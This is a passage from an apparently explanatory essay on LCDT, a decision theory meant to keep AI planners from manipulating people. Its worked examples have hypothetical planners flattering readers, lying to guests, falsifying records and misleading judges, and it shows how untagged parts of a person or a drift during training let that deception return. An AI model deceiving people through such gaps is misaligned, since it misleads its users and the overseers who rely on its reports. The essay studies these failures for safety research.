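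They suggest that a future version could check for loops between policies. A single agent with a good memory can plan its last decision first and work backwards, so its policies do not depend on each other in a circle. In the assistance game, the human's best way to signal a preference depends on how the robot will interpret the signal, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how the human signals, so the check would indicate two agents. It would be less reliable for a forgetful agent, such as the absent-minded planner on which Shimi and Hubinger test LCDT, because a forgetful agent's policies can also form a loop.

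Two agents that share a goal do not always behave as one. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two players each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 if they both choose 1, both get 1 if they both choose 0, and otherwise they get nothing. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate players can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The one-agent model therefore wrongly rules out both players choosing 0. It would be accurate if each player assumed that the other would respond to their choice in the best way.

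This kind of merging is harmless for LCDT, which cuts links to all other decision nodes, including the planner's own later ones. If the planner is the robot and the algorithm lists the human's later decision as the robot's own, LCDT still cuts the link to that decision.

Ownership matters for a rule that exempts the planner's own decisions. A designer might want this exemption because a planner normally relies on its own later decisions to carry out a plan in several steps. Suppose such a planner writes leaflets for a patient. Both gain if she recovers, but she also wants to avoid side effects. A full leaflet is worth 1 to the planner for accuracy, and the patient then takes the medicine with probability 0.3. A leaflet that omits the side effects is worth 0 for accuracy but raises the probability to 0.8. If she takes the medicine, she recovers, which is worth 5 to the planner.

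Because the planner and the patient share a utility, Algorithm 2 treats them as one agent. The rule then leaves the link to the patient's decision in place, so the planner compares 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 for the full leaflet with 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 for the incomplete one, and hides the side effects. If each decision were assigned to its correct owner, the rule would cut the link, and the full leaflet would be better by 1. LCDT favours the full leaflet by 1 under either labelling.

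Ownership also matters for debate, a proposed oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that debate relies on the debaters being adversaries. If they effectively form one agent with some other goal, an analysis that treats them as opponents would overstate how safe the method is.

### An agent that disappears

A second case from Kenton and colleagues produces a missed agent. Two agents make one choice each. The first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects both utilities. Suppose a guest reviews every hotel where she stays:

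Review → Hotel's earnings

Service → Hotel's earnings

Service → Guest's comfort

A hotel guest's review comes after her stay, so it cannot make that stay more comfortable. But hotels treat known reviewers well, and this may be why she writes reviews. Her policy affects her comfort by changing the hotel's policy, even though the graph has no path from Review to Guest's comfort. The lack of a path violates the first assumption of Theorem 1, which requires a causal path from an agent's decisions to its utilities.

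Algorithm 1 holds the hotel's policy fixed while it tests the guest's. If the hotel treats the guest the same way whatever she does, she gains nothing by changing how she reviews. The algorithm therefore finds no response and no terminal edge. It labels Review and Guest's comfort as chance nodes, but still labels the hotel's decision and utility correctly.

Suppose a planner for a booking website receives a reward of 5 when a guest posts a review. An honest reminder produces a review with probability 0.2. A false story that the staff will lose their jobs without good reviews raises the probability to 0.6, but preparing it reduces the reward by 1. If Review is a chance node, the planner calculates an expected reward of 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 for the reminder and 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2.0 for the story, so it lies to the guest. If Review has a tag, the story still reduces the reward by 1 but brings no gain.

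Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use their policies in this way, but people often do. Threats, promises and reputations work by changing what others expect someone to do, and carrying out a threat may bring no benefit at the time. A designer can reduce the problem by modelling several stays. If the hotel can read the guest's earlier reviews, a path runs from this review through the next hotel's service to her comfort on the next trip, and the algorithm can find her decision.

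### A firm, its employees and a market

An institution raises the same question as the actor-critic system, because its parts may not share the goal of the whole. Kenton and colleagues' price-setting firm is an example. Suppose it makes lamps for 10 each and sells 100 − s × price of them, where s is the customers' sensitivity to price. Its profit is then:

(price − 10) × (100 − s × price)

At s = 2, the best price is 30, which gives a profit of 800. At s = 5, the firm would sell nothing at 30, and the best price is 15. If a government agency bought all the lamps for a fixed sum, regardless of the listed price, the firm would have no reason to change that price when its customers changed. The link from the rule for profit to the pricing policy is therefore terminal, and Price is a decision.

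Inside the firm, an analyst estimates s and gets a bonus for accuracy. A manager enters the estimate into a formula and gets a bonus based on the profit it projects. If customers become more sensitive but the experimenter holds the analyst's estimate at 2, the manager keeps the price at 30. If the analyst is free to respond, she reports 5 and the price falls to 15. She changes her estimate to keep it accurate, and the manager changes the price to increase projected profit. Neither is pursuing the firm's actual profit, but together they set prices as if they were.

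This is the actor-critic graph again, with the analyst as critic and the manager as actor. Some economists regard a firm as a legal fiction that serves as a hub for contracts between individuals. The detailed model fits this view because people make all the decisions in it. But a modeller who omits the analyst and the manager can still treat the firm as an agent and predict its prices correctly if the analyst's estimates are accurate.

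A market can respond to its customers in much the same way even if no one sets the price for a purpose. Suppose an exchange uses a rule that raises the price of a metal each day if buyers want more than sellers offer, and lowers it if they want less. If buyers want 100 − 2 × price and sellers offer 3 × price, the price settles at 20. If buyers become more sensitive to price and want 100 − 7 × price, it settles at 10.

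The second condition for a terminal edge distinguishes the exchange from the firm. Suppose the experimenter makes buyers and sellers ignore the price, so that it no longer affects how much they trade. If sellers offer 50 units a day, the price keeps rising when buyers want 60 and keeps falling when they want only 40. The price still responds to demand even though it no longer affects trade, so the link is not terminal.

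Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion is more permissive. They count a group as a collective agent when treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour, and they mention a market of buyers and sellers as an intuitive example. In simple textbook conditions, the market price is the one a single agent would choose to maximise the combined gains of buyers and sellers. If the price does not affect trade, that agent would be indifferent between all prices, so a rising price does not contradict the description. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent does not change its policy without a reason, and the exchange fails their test because it changes its policy without one.

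Leaving the price untagged can be dangerous if the model contains no traders. A planner that owns some of the metal might spread a false rumour of a shortage. If its model includes only the rumour, the price and its own profit, the model has no tagged decision, and the planner expects the full rise in price. If the model also includes the buyers' orders as tagged decisions, LCDT cuts the link from the rumour to the orders.

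### Groups with views of their own

Philosophical accounts of group agency usually require something like beliefs and desires, whereas *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* considers only behaviour. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives the philosopher Christian List's definition of an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A company could meet this definition through its accounts, targets and decision-making procedures. In *Collective Wisdom*, List treats a central bank's monetary policy committee as a candidate for agency, but not a random crowd of pedestrians, because the crowd is not integrated enough.

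The adaptation test classifies the crowd differently. If people walking to a station learn that the left-hand street has become slow, more of them take the right-hand one. If both streets always took the same time, they would have no reason to switch. A coarse variable for the share of the crowd that turns left would therefore count as a decision, with travel time as its utility. This label is safer for LCDT, and it is correct because the variable summarises decisions. A planner that could put up a false "road closed" sign should not rely on diverting the pedestrians, whether or not they form a single agent.

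A group can also reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke its terms.

| | Valid contract? | Terms broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
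| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority views are inconsistent with one another, even though each judge's own views are consistent. The court can vote directly on liability and find for the defendant, although most judges accept each of the premises that together imply liability. It can instead vote on the premises and find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree.

List and Pettit prove that the difficulty is general. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat all members alike, settle every issue by the same rule from the votes on that issue alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of conclusions. Voting on the premises keeps the court consistent by giving up the third condition, since the court deduces its answer on liability from its other answers. Its judgement on liability can then differ from the majority's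 view, which is one reason to credit such a group with a mind of its own.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* looks for signs of such a mind in the US Supreme Court by examining how later cases use the Court's decisions in dilemmas of this kind. If premises that only a minority of the justices supported carry as much weight as reasons that a majority supported, that would be evidence of a separate group mind. If the majority's reasons carry more weight, the Court's views would reduce to those of its members. But this method measures how lawyers and judges treat past decisions, not whether the Court would decide differently if its decisions had different consequences.

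The court's procedure also determines which variables need tags. Suppose the court votes on the premises, and a planner wants it to find for the defendant. A misleading brief could persuade Judge 3 that the defendant kept to the terms, which would change the majority on that premise and make the ruling "not liable". Judge 3's personal verdict is "not liable" both before and after the brief, so a model that represents the judges only by their personal verdicts would have a direct link from the brief to the court's ruling. If the designer tagged the three verdicts but not the ruling, LCDT would leave this link in place, and the planner would have a reason to mislead Judge 3. The designer needs to tag either the votes on the premises or the ruling.

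### Measuring whether a country acts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues tested how well a one-agent description fits groups that make decisions in different ways. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country will pollute. Each citizen gains something from national pollution but dislikes global pollution. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted each country's new level of pollution by treating each country as one agent. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to infer the countries' preferences from those of their citizens. The table gives the average error on 500 further changes, summed over the five countries. The baseline predicts no change in pollution.

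| How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its citizens' combined welfare | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Lets a randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the first method, payments between citizens give them a reason to report their preferences truthfully. The countries then behave exactly like agents because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the utility the model assigns to a country.

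For the median vote, the low error is weaker evidence than it seems. In the coarse model, a country's pollution q depends on its taste for pollution α, its aversion to global pollution δ, and the global total Q:

q = α/2 − δQ

Setting each country's α to 2(q + δQ) exactly reproduces whatever pollution levels the five countries choose. The network could set every country's α using the preferences of all 1,000 citizens, so it could also have fitted countries that were not pursuing any stable goal of their own. The result shows that pollution was predictable from the citizens' preferences. A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on the preferences of its own citizens.

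An agent may still be present despite the poor result for randomly chosen citizens. In every run, each country does exactly what one person wants, but the model cannot predict who that person will be. A designer who tagged only countries with a low prediction error would leave these five untagged, even though a planner could influence each of them by misleading a single citizen.

### Tagging the company, the staff or both

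Suppose a planner sells boxes to the lamp company. An order is worth 5 to the planner, which can try to get one in three ways. It can lower its price, which the company's purchasing software reads automatically. It can fill in a product form misleadingly, to make a clerk more likely to recommend the purchase. Or it can falsify the stock record in a shared database, so that the company seems to be running out of boxes. The clerk's recommendation is also worth 3 to the planner directly, because other customers see it.

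Price → Order → Revenue

Stock record → Order

Form → Recommendation → Order

Recommendation → Reputation

An ordinary, honest offer is worth 1 in itself. Lowering the price reduces this to 0.5, and either kind of deception reduces it to 0.

| Option | Value in itself | Chance of recommendation | Chance of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lower price | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
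| Misleading form | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| False stock record | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The next table shows what an LCDT planner computes, except for amounts it treats as fixed. In the second row, the planner's prior is that it will fill in the form honestly, so it expects the clerk to respond as they would to an honest form.

| Tags | Ordinary offer | Lower price | Misleading form | False stock record | Planner's choice |
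|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 4.6 | misleading form |
| Clerk's recommendation | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | false stock record |
| Company's order | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | misleading form |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | ordinary offer |

If the designer tags only the clerk, the planner can still deceive the company through a database that no employee reads. Tagging only the company's order removes the motive to falsify the database, but the planner still deceives the clerk to get her recommendation. The designer therefore needs both tags. The drawback is that the planner then never lowers its price, even though a lower price would deceive nobody and would be worth 4.1, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary offer.

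The company's tag matters more as software replaces its staff. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, whose beliefs and goals might differ from those of the systems inside them. Such groups might also emerge from a market in AI services without anyone designing them. A company like this has no clerk to tag, and an outsider may not know which of its components respond to what. The designer can still apply the adaptation test by asking whether the company's orders would change if extra boxes were no longer useful to it.

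## A person described as parts: what happens when an agent is missed

The lamp company consists of people, so a designer who models it in more detail finds new decisions to tag. If she then models one of those people in more detail, she may find no decisions at all. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* raises this as an objection to its own rule. If the planner's causal model represents a human as parts, such as nerve signals and muscle movements, and no single part is an agent, then LCDT cuts nothing, and the planner deceives the human whenever doing so serves its goal.

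A commenter on the post imagined the planner's point of view. The planner accepts that it can never influence an agent, but it has found some inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that bring about what it wants. Both descriptions of the human are true, because she makes decisions and has a brain whose cells follow physical rules.

### Why the reader might disappear from the model

A planner might describe people as parts simply because the detail can improve its predictions. Joe Collman, another commenter, asked how finely an LCDT planner would have to divide a person, and was told that a competitive planner would probably need more than a single probability distribution for the whole person. A causal model would at least show which variables represent the person, whereas a neural network might spread that representation across all its weights. Collman doubted that a learned model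 would represent people so separately. It might combine one general account of how people behave with a few facts about each individual. An overseer looking for the reader would then find the general account and a list of her traits, neither of which looks like a decision.

A model can also leave out the reader because it is too crude. The first commenter's other example was a planner that learns from records. If people approved 90% of past flattering reports, the planner can multiply 0.9 by the value of approval without considering any agent. The reply was that an LCDT planner may learn this relation but loses it when it chooses. That is true if the model stores the relation as a path through the reader, but not if it stores a direct link from the report to the bonus, because then there is no variable to tag as an agent.

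The adaptation test would not necessarily restore the agent label, because a nerve cell follows the same rule regardless of what approval leads to. If the model also has variables for the reader's memories, even her learning from experience follows fixed rules, so Algorithm 2 labels every part a chance node. Those labels are correct for the variables it was given. Copying human judgement would not help much either, since hardly anyone calls a nerve cell an agent.

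### Flattery that works through mood and belief

In the report example, flattery forfeits the 1 earned for accuracy but raises the chance of an approval worth 5 from 0.2 to 0.9. Suppose that 0.3 of this rise comes from putting the reader in a good mood, and 0.4 from making her believe that the work is going better than it is:

Report → Mood → Approval

Report → Belief → Approval

Approval → Bonus

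Approval now represents a mouse click at the end of a chain of muscle movements, and it is a chance node in the model unless someone tags it. The table shows the planner's calculation under different tags, assuming its prior is to report honestly. If the two effects add up, any other prior raises both values in a row by the same amount.

| Tagged variables | Rise in approval the planner counts on | Value of honest report | Value of flattering report | Planner's choice |
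|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | flattering |
| Belief | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | flattering |
| Mood | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | flattering |
| Mood and Belief | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | honest |
| Approval | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | honest |

Let r be the rise in the chance of approval that flattery still produces through untagged parts. Flattery gains the planner 5r and loses it 1, so the planner flatters whenever r is above 0.2. Mood and belief each account for a rise of more than 0.2, so the planner still flatters if only one of them is tagged.

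The last row of the table suggests an easier method, tagging the point where the routes meet. A tag on the click cuts both routes, however many parts lie behind it, but it covers only effects that pass through the click. Suppose a camera in the office also scores the reader's smile, a smile is worth 2 to the planner, and flattery raises the probability of a smile by 0.6. Flattery then gains the planner 1.2 without going through the click, so the planner flatters again. To prevent this, the designer would have to tag every output through which the reader affects the planner's utility.

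As with links that are only weakened, higher stakes leave less room for error. If approval is worth B instead of 5, the planner flatters whenever r exceeds 1/B. Suppose 100 parts of the reader carry the influence equally, so each accounts for a rise of 0.007.

| Value of approval | Largest r at which honesty still pays | Untagged parts, out of 100, that bring back flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 29 |
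| 50 | 0.02 | 3 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the planner flatters because it expects to gain 500 × 0.007 = 3.5 from a single part. The reader still gets the whole flattering report, and her actual chance of approving it rises to 0.9.

The effects of mood and belief may not simply add. Suppose flattery works only on a reader who is both pleased and misinformed. If the designer tags Belief, the planner treats the chance that she is misinformed as fixed at 1 − h, where h is the planner's prior probability of reporting honestly. Pleasing her then raises the chance of approval by 0.7 × (1 − h), and the planner flatters if h is below about 0.71. Suppose instead that either effect alone produces the full increase, and that the planner's prior is to report honestly (h = 1). Tagging Belief then removes none of the influence, because mood alone still raises the chance of approval by 0.7.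 Tagging one of the two routes can therefore remove all of the influence the planner counts on, or none of it.

### A reader who adapts only some of the time

People are only partial agents by the adaptation test, because some of their responses change with the consequences and others don't. Suppose the reader hears that approved reports now go straight to customers and starts checking the figures. Flattery's effect through her belief falls from 0.4 to 0.1, but its effect through her mood stays at 0.3. She has adapted as a whole, but a designer who tests mood and belief separately would tag only Belief and leave Mood as a chance node. The planner would then flatter her, because 5 × 0.3 exceeds 1.

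Behaviour can also vary with the situation. The reader might weigh reports carefully during the day but, in her last ten minutes at work, approve anything that looks good on the first page, regardless of the consequences. A detailed model might have separate variables for daytime and late approvals, and only the daytime variable would pass the test. If flattery raises the chance of approval from 0.2 to 0.9 at either time, the planner expects 2.0 from an honest report at any hour, 1.0 from a flattering one during the day and 4.5 from a flattering one just before she goes home. It would therefore wait until the end of the day and send a flattering report.

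For LCDT, it is safer to tag everything a person does as a decision if she adapts in at least one situation, because a manipulator would look for the moments when she responds like a tool. This falsely tags some involuntary actions, such as jumping at a loud noise.

### What incomplete tags still prevent

Holtman's point about imperfect tags can hold within one person as well as between people. Suppose the planner can separate the two ingredients of flattery, compliments and false figures. Compliments reduce its accuracy by 0.4 and work through mood, while false figures reduce it by 0.6 and work through belief.

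| Report | Value with no tags | Value with Belief tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Compliments only | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| False figures only | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both | 4.5 | 2.5 |

With no tags, the planner uses both. With Belief tagged, it compliments the reader but gives her the true figures. This is an improvement, and a designer might gladly accept it over having no tags. But the tag does not limit how hard the planner tries to influence her mood. A more capable planner might find a message that affects mood twice as strongly, and the tag on Belief would not discourage it from sending that message. Holtman regarded LCDT as a useful part of a safe design but not as a perfect safeguard against deception.

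The reply to the comment about biological neural nets proposed a more complete remedy, in which the model records that it has split an agent into parts and the planner still treats the whole agent as beyond its influence. Collman similarly argued that it can't be acceptable for a planner to influence people just because its model represents them as collections of non-agent components.

In the report example, this would work if the model listed Mood, Belief, the click and the smile as parts of one reader. LCDT could then cut every link that enters the group from outside. But it is hard to decide what to put on the list. If the smile is left out, the planner flatters the reader to get a smile on camera. The planner also needs to predict what its own report will look like, which it can't do if the list includes her screen. Her notebook is a harder case, because she relies on it much as she relies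 on her memory, and a planner able to write in it could mislead her. In the kind of model Collman described, one general account serves every person, so the list might have to include variables that also represent everybody else.

### Splitting a variable that holds more than a person

Holtman's room has the opposite problem. A single variable covers both people and objects, so the designer has to split it, and there are a great many ways to do so. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2021) calls a set of features a factorization if every combination of their values picks out exactly one state. A room described by four yes-or-no facts has 16 states, and Garrabrant's table lists 181,880,899,201 factorizations for a set of that size.

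For example, a room with a helper who is willing or unwilling and a vase that is intact or broken has four possible states. A third feature, Match, is "yes" if the helper is willing and the vase intact, or if the helper is unwilling and the vase broken. Any two of the three features identify the state, so a learned model could use Vase and Match and have no variable for the helper. If a designer tagged Match in that model, the planner would treat Match as fixed and predict that breaking the vase changes whether the helper is willing. Garrabrant makes the same point with a coloured number, whose colour (blue or green) and value (0 or 1) are more basic concepts than one that mixes the two.

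He proposes to recognise the more basic features by their independence. Suppose the helper is willing 30% of the time, the vase is intact 90% of the time, and neither affects the other. Match is then "yes" 30% of the time when the vase is intact and 70% of the time when it is broken. Match is not independent of either Vase or Helper, so the data support splitting the room into Helper and Vase.

This sign can fail. If the helper is willing exactly half the time, Vase and Match are independent too. If the vase is also intact half the time, all four states are equally likely and every pair of features is independent. Garrabrant acknowledges that his framework has no reasonable way to handle this case. Real helpers also notice broken vases. If a breakage upsets the helper, the two features the designer wants are no longer independent, and she needs a method that can infer the independent causes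 behind them.

### Keeping the whole and its parts in one model

A designer might prefer to keep the reader and her parts together, so that a tag on the reader protects the parts. Ordinary causal graphs are poorly suited to this. Let Leaning be the sum of the reader's mood and belief, measured by how much each favours approval. Her chance of approving depends only on Leaning, and two graphs fit everything anyone could observe:

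Mood and Belief → Leaning → Approval

Leaning ← Mood and Belief → Approval

Nobody can change the sum without changing what goes into it, so no experiment on the reader could tell the two graphs apart. The difference still matters for LCDT. If the designer tags Leaning, the cut blocks all influence on Approval in the first graph, and the planner is honest. In the second graph, Mood and Belief still affect Approval directly, so the planner expects 4.5 from flattery and chooses it.

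*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is with causal graphs in general. Its example has three variables: a list of numbers, their average, and a noisy reading of the average. Anyone who knows the average learns nothing more about the reading from the list, and anyone who knows the list learns nothing more about it from the average. Under the rules for causal graphs, these two independences would together imply that the list and the average give no information about the reading, which is false. So no causal graph of the three variables captures exactly the independences that hold.

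Their alternative starts from independent sources of variation and treats every variable, however coarse, as a function of them. The history of a variable is the smallest set of sources that determines it. In the example of the reader, the sources could be the planner's choice (c), ordinary changes in her mood (m), what she already knew (b) and chance at the moment of the click (k).

| Variable | History |
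|---|---|
| Report | c |
| Mood | c, m |
| Belief | c, b |
| Leaning | c, m, b |
| Approval | c, m, b, k |

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no source. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every set of probabilities for the sources. They extend the result to independence given a third variable, the case that causal graphs get wrong. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's, so Mood comes before Leaning, and Leaning before Approval. This lets a model include both the whole and the parts without contradiction.

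A rule for tags could use this information to detect that c appears in the history of something tagged, whether the model represents that thing as one variable or a thousand. But the order of variables in a history isn't enough to identify which ones are parts of the reader. In the table, Mood and Report both come before Leaning, although mood is part of the reader and the report is only something she reads.

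Even with the right parts, "the reader stays as she was" may not have a definite meaning, because the same Leaning can come from a good mood and a poor opinion of the work, or from the reverse. Under Garrabrant's condition, setting a coarse variable is well defined relative to an outcome if the finer details behind the variable carry no further information about that outcome. The condition holds for approval, which depends only on Leaning. The camera responds to mood, however, so the condition fails for the smile, and the planner's calculation would depend on which mixture of mood and belief it filled in.

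When they wrote their post, Shimi and Hubinger were considering moving from causal graphs to finite factored sets, but had not looked into it in detail. Hubinger pointed out that dividing a node into smaller nodes is a problem for every approach based on causal decision theory, and hoped that factored sets would help. Garrabrant's paper gives some grounds for that hope. A factored set can represent an agent within a larger one by using one factor for the smaller agent, one for the rest of the larger agent and one for the environment. But it would not determine which factors to tag as agents. Garrabrant notes that a model with one factor for an agent and another for its surroundings does not record which is the agent. He also leaves open whether any algorithm can always work out the order of variables from facts about independence, and whether a fast one exists. His main results cover only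 finite sets, and he expects some of the applications he sketches to be dead ends.

### Who draws the graph and places the tags

The argument that LCDT avoids deception assumes the planner already has a causal graph with the agents tagged. In a capable AI system, the learner, the part that works out how the world works, would have to build that graph. Hubinger treats learning as separate from the edits LCDT makes at decision time, so the argument does not show that the learner ignores its effects on people, or that it will keep representing them as people.

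Using LCDT to choose the description would not help much. A better model of the reader is useful only through the planner's later decisions, and LCDT cuts the links to those decisions. The planner would be indifferent between modelling her as one agent and modelling her as parts, so it would have no reason to keep the tag.

If developers train the whole system, they select for causal graphs that lead to high training scores. Suppose two planners both follow LCDT, but one tags the reader as an agent and the other models her as a set of untagged parts. Suppose also that the training score is the reward each planner actually receives, including the bonus for approval. The planner with the tag writes honest reports and averages 2.0, while the other writes flattering reports and averages 4.5. Training would favour the planner without the tag, even though nobody intended this and neither planner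 tried to remove a tag.

The change could also happen gradually. Suppose approval is worth 5 in some training tasks, 50 in others and 500 in the rest. A planner with r = 0.01 is honest in the first two kinds of task and flatters in the third, where it earns 500 × 0.7 − 1 = 349 more than a fully tagged planner. If r grows to 0.03, it also flatters when approval is worth 50 and earns another 34 there. Each increase in r that leads the planner to flatter in another kind of task raises its score, so a small gap in the tags could grow during training.

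Under a stricter rule, a tag at any level of description could protect all the levels below it. Training on earnings would then favour models that never form the concept of the reader, because without that concept they have no tag to protect the lower levels.

This depends on what the developers reward. If they score accuracy alone, the honest planner gets 1 and the flatterer gets 0, so training favours the tag. If they train the planner to imitate, the use Shimi and Hubinger mainly have in mind, the score need not include a reader's approval. Developers could also train the tagger separately on human-labelled examples and freeze it before they train the planner on anything else. But the learner could still change its variables afterwards, and the frozen tagger might miss a person described in the new ones.

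Shimi and Hubinger suggest that if someone solved the tagging problem, overseers could check both that a system decides roughly as LCDT prescribes and that its tagged model is acceptable. Inspecting a detailed model for untagged people would be hard, but developers could estimate residual influence from the planner's behaviour. They could place the planner in a simulated office, raise the value of approval in steps, and look for the point at which it starts to flatter. In the example, a planner that stays honest when approval is worth 500 has an r of at most 0.002. Developers would have to repeat the test for each kind of influence, because a planner that never flatters may still have an untagged route through fear or fatigue.

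## A door, a pump and a burnt kite: what the planner stops seeing once something is tagged

Tags, whether false or correct, can hide effects that the planner ought to avoid. A designer might still decide to tag anything that could conceivably be an agent, because a single untagged part of a person can bring manipulation back. Shimi and Hubinger consider extra tags the more cautious error, and in the length-check example the false tag only made the planner earn less than it could have.

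### Asking someone to open a door

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* says that an LCDT planner "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". Suppose a delivery robot plans with LCDT. Getting through the door is worth 10, and a long detour is worth 6. A person standing nearby opens the door with probability 0.9 if the robot asks and 0.05 if it doesn't. Asking takes time worth 0.1. The best plan is to ask, with an expected value of 10 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 8.9.

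If the person's decision is tagged, the robot calculates that asking makes no difference to whether the door opens, so asking always looks 0.1 worse than waiting in silence. Whether the robot waits or takes the detour depends on its prior.

| Prior probability of asking | Ask | Wait in silence | Detour | Robot's choice | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 6.00 | detour | 6.0 |
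| 0.5 | 4.65 | 4.75 | 6.00 | detour | 6.0 |
| 1 | 8.90 | 9.00 | 6.00 | wait | 0.5 |

In the last row, the robot stands in front of a closed door, expecting the person to respond to a request it never makes. A prior based on the robot's own record would soon correct that expectation, but the robot would then take the detour every time.

Human approval causes the same difficulty. In one of the post's test problems, the planner chooses between two actions, and a person gives it 1 for the action they wanted and 0 for the other. LCDT cuts the link to the person, so both actions look equally good, even if the planner knows which one the person wants. If a formula checks directly whether the action matches the wanted one, LCDT has no link to cut and the planner chooses correctly. Holtman pointed out in the comments that in reinforcement learning, if a person supplies the reward, the planner expects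 random behaviour to do as well as any other. If an untagged sensor or program supplies it, LCDT may work very well, and tagging bystanders as agents still removes the motive to deceive them.

A designer who also tags the scoring program, just to be safe, therefore removes the planner's reason to do its job. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which a designer deletes all of a planner's utility nodes. This makes the planner indifferent to everything, but its reward function then has no effect on what it does. Enough extra tags would have the same result, because every path to utility would run through one. A planner with only a few false tags can be more dangerous, because it still pursues goals.

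### A pump controller with a false tag

Suppose a planner runs the machines in a workshop where a pump keeps groundwater out of the basement. An automatic controller runs the pump while the machines draw a normal amount of power, but shuts it off when they draw too much. The planner gains an extra 0.01 for high power and loses 100 for a flood.

Power → Controller → Pump → Flood

With an accurate model, the planner values normal power at 0 and high power at −99.99, so it keeps the power normal. Suppose the designer tags the controller because it seems to look after the pump. If the planner's prior probability of choosing normal power is n, the planner now expects the pump to run with probability n whichever power level it chooses.

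| n | Value of normal power | Value of high power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| 0 | −100.00 | −99.99 |

High power scores 0.01 higher in every row, so the planner chooses it and floods the basement. In the first row, it expects the basement to stay dry. The planner can still learn that high power stops the pump, and a prior based on its own record would move towards the last row. It would then predict every flood correctly but still cause it by choosing high power, because it would calculate that the basement would flood whatever it chose.

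The planner may also fail to react when something else stops the pump. Suppose a fuse blows, and sandbags that cost 1 would prevent the damage. The planner puts out the sandbags if its forecast for the controller takes the fuse into account. But if it always assumes that the pump runs 99.5% of the time, it expects to lose only 0.5 without the sandbags, so it doesn't use them.

An older proposal has a similar weakness. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalized Chris Olah's idea of an AI system that maximizes its reward but ignores any effect through, for example, the program that computes the reward. A commenter on Taylor's post described a coin flip that matters only because it affects whether somebody presses a shutdown button. A system that ignores the button also ignores the coin, but the commenter wanted a system that would prepare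 for a likely shutdown without trying to influence the button.

Farquhar and colleagues show that a planner can do something close to this. In their ice-cream example, they made the planner take a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes shoved the person into the river by accident. The planner then took the short path, and its average reward was 1.43 instead of 1. It takes the person's current position into account at each decision, but never plans to change that position.

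In the workshop, a planner like this would detect that the pump had stopped and put out sandbags to limit the damage, which costs 1, while keeping the machines at high power. The best response is to go back to normal power, which costs 0.01 and makes the controller restart the pump. The planner leaves out that effect because it runs through the controller.

### A gain of 0.01 against a loss of 100

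In the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Joe Collman made the general objection that an LCDT planner will accept any loss that runs through an agent's decision in return for the slightest gain that doesn't, even if the tags are correct. His example was a planner that deletes itself to free up disk space worth 0.01, although its later work is worth 100. It treats its later decisions as another agent's, so it assumes that its later self will produce the same output whether or not it deletes itself.

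The planner can also ignore a loss that comes about through a person's decision. Suppose that switching off the lamp above a gauge saves the planner 0.01 in electricity, but the operator then can't read the gauge and leaves a valve open, which costs the planner 100. The planner switches off the lamp, even though it has learned that the operator needs the light. It would still count the risk that she trips in the dark, because tripping is not a decision. Collman expected such a planner to behave unacceptably for almost any goal, wherever its actions could have bad side effects on people.

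Farquhar and colleagues state that removing a planner's incentive to influence something is safe only if the thing is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives use as a mallet. Removing the motive to open the box is enough to keep it shut. Neither the workshop pump nor the operator is stable in this sense, and an ordinary change in power is enough to stop the pump.

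They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them. But they imagine a user whose current views make radicalizing content the most interesting recommendation. A recommender system could then radicalize the user without having an incentive to do so. One example can show that something is unstable, but they regard proving stability as an open problem.

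Wrongly tagging something as an agent errs on the side of caution only if ordinary activity seldom disturbs that thing. If a false tag only loses some income, the threshold for tagging can be low. But if falsely tagging a controller leads to a flood with a loss of 100, and missing an agent would mean a loss of 5, the threshold is 100 / (100 + 5). The designer should then tag the controller only if she is more than 95% sure that it is an agent.

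### What developers can correct in training

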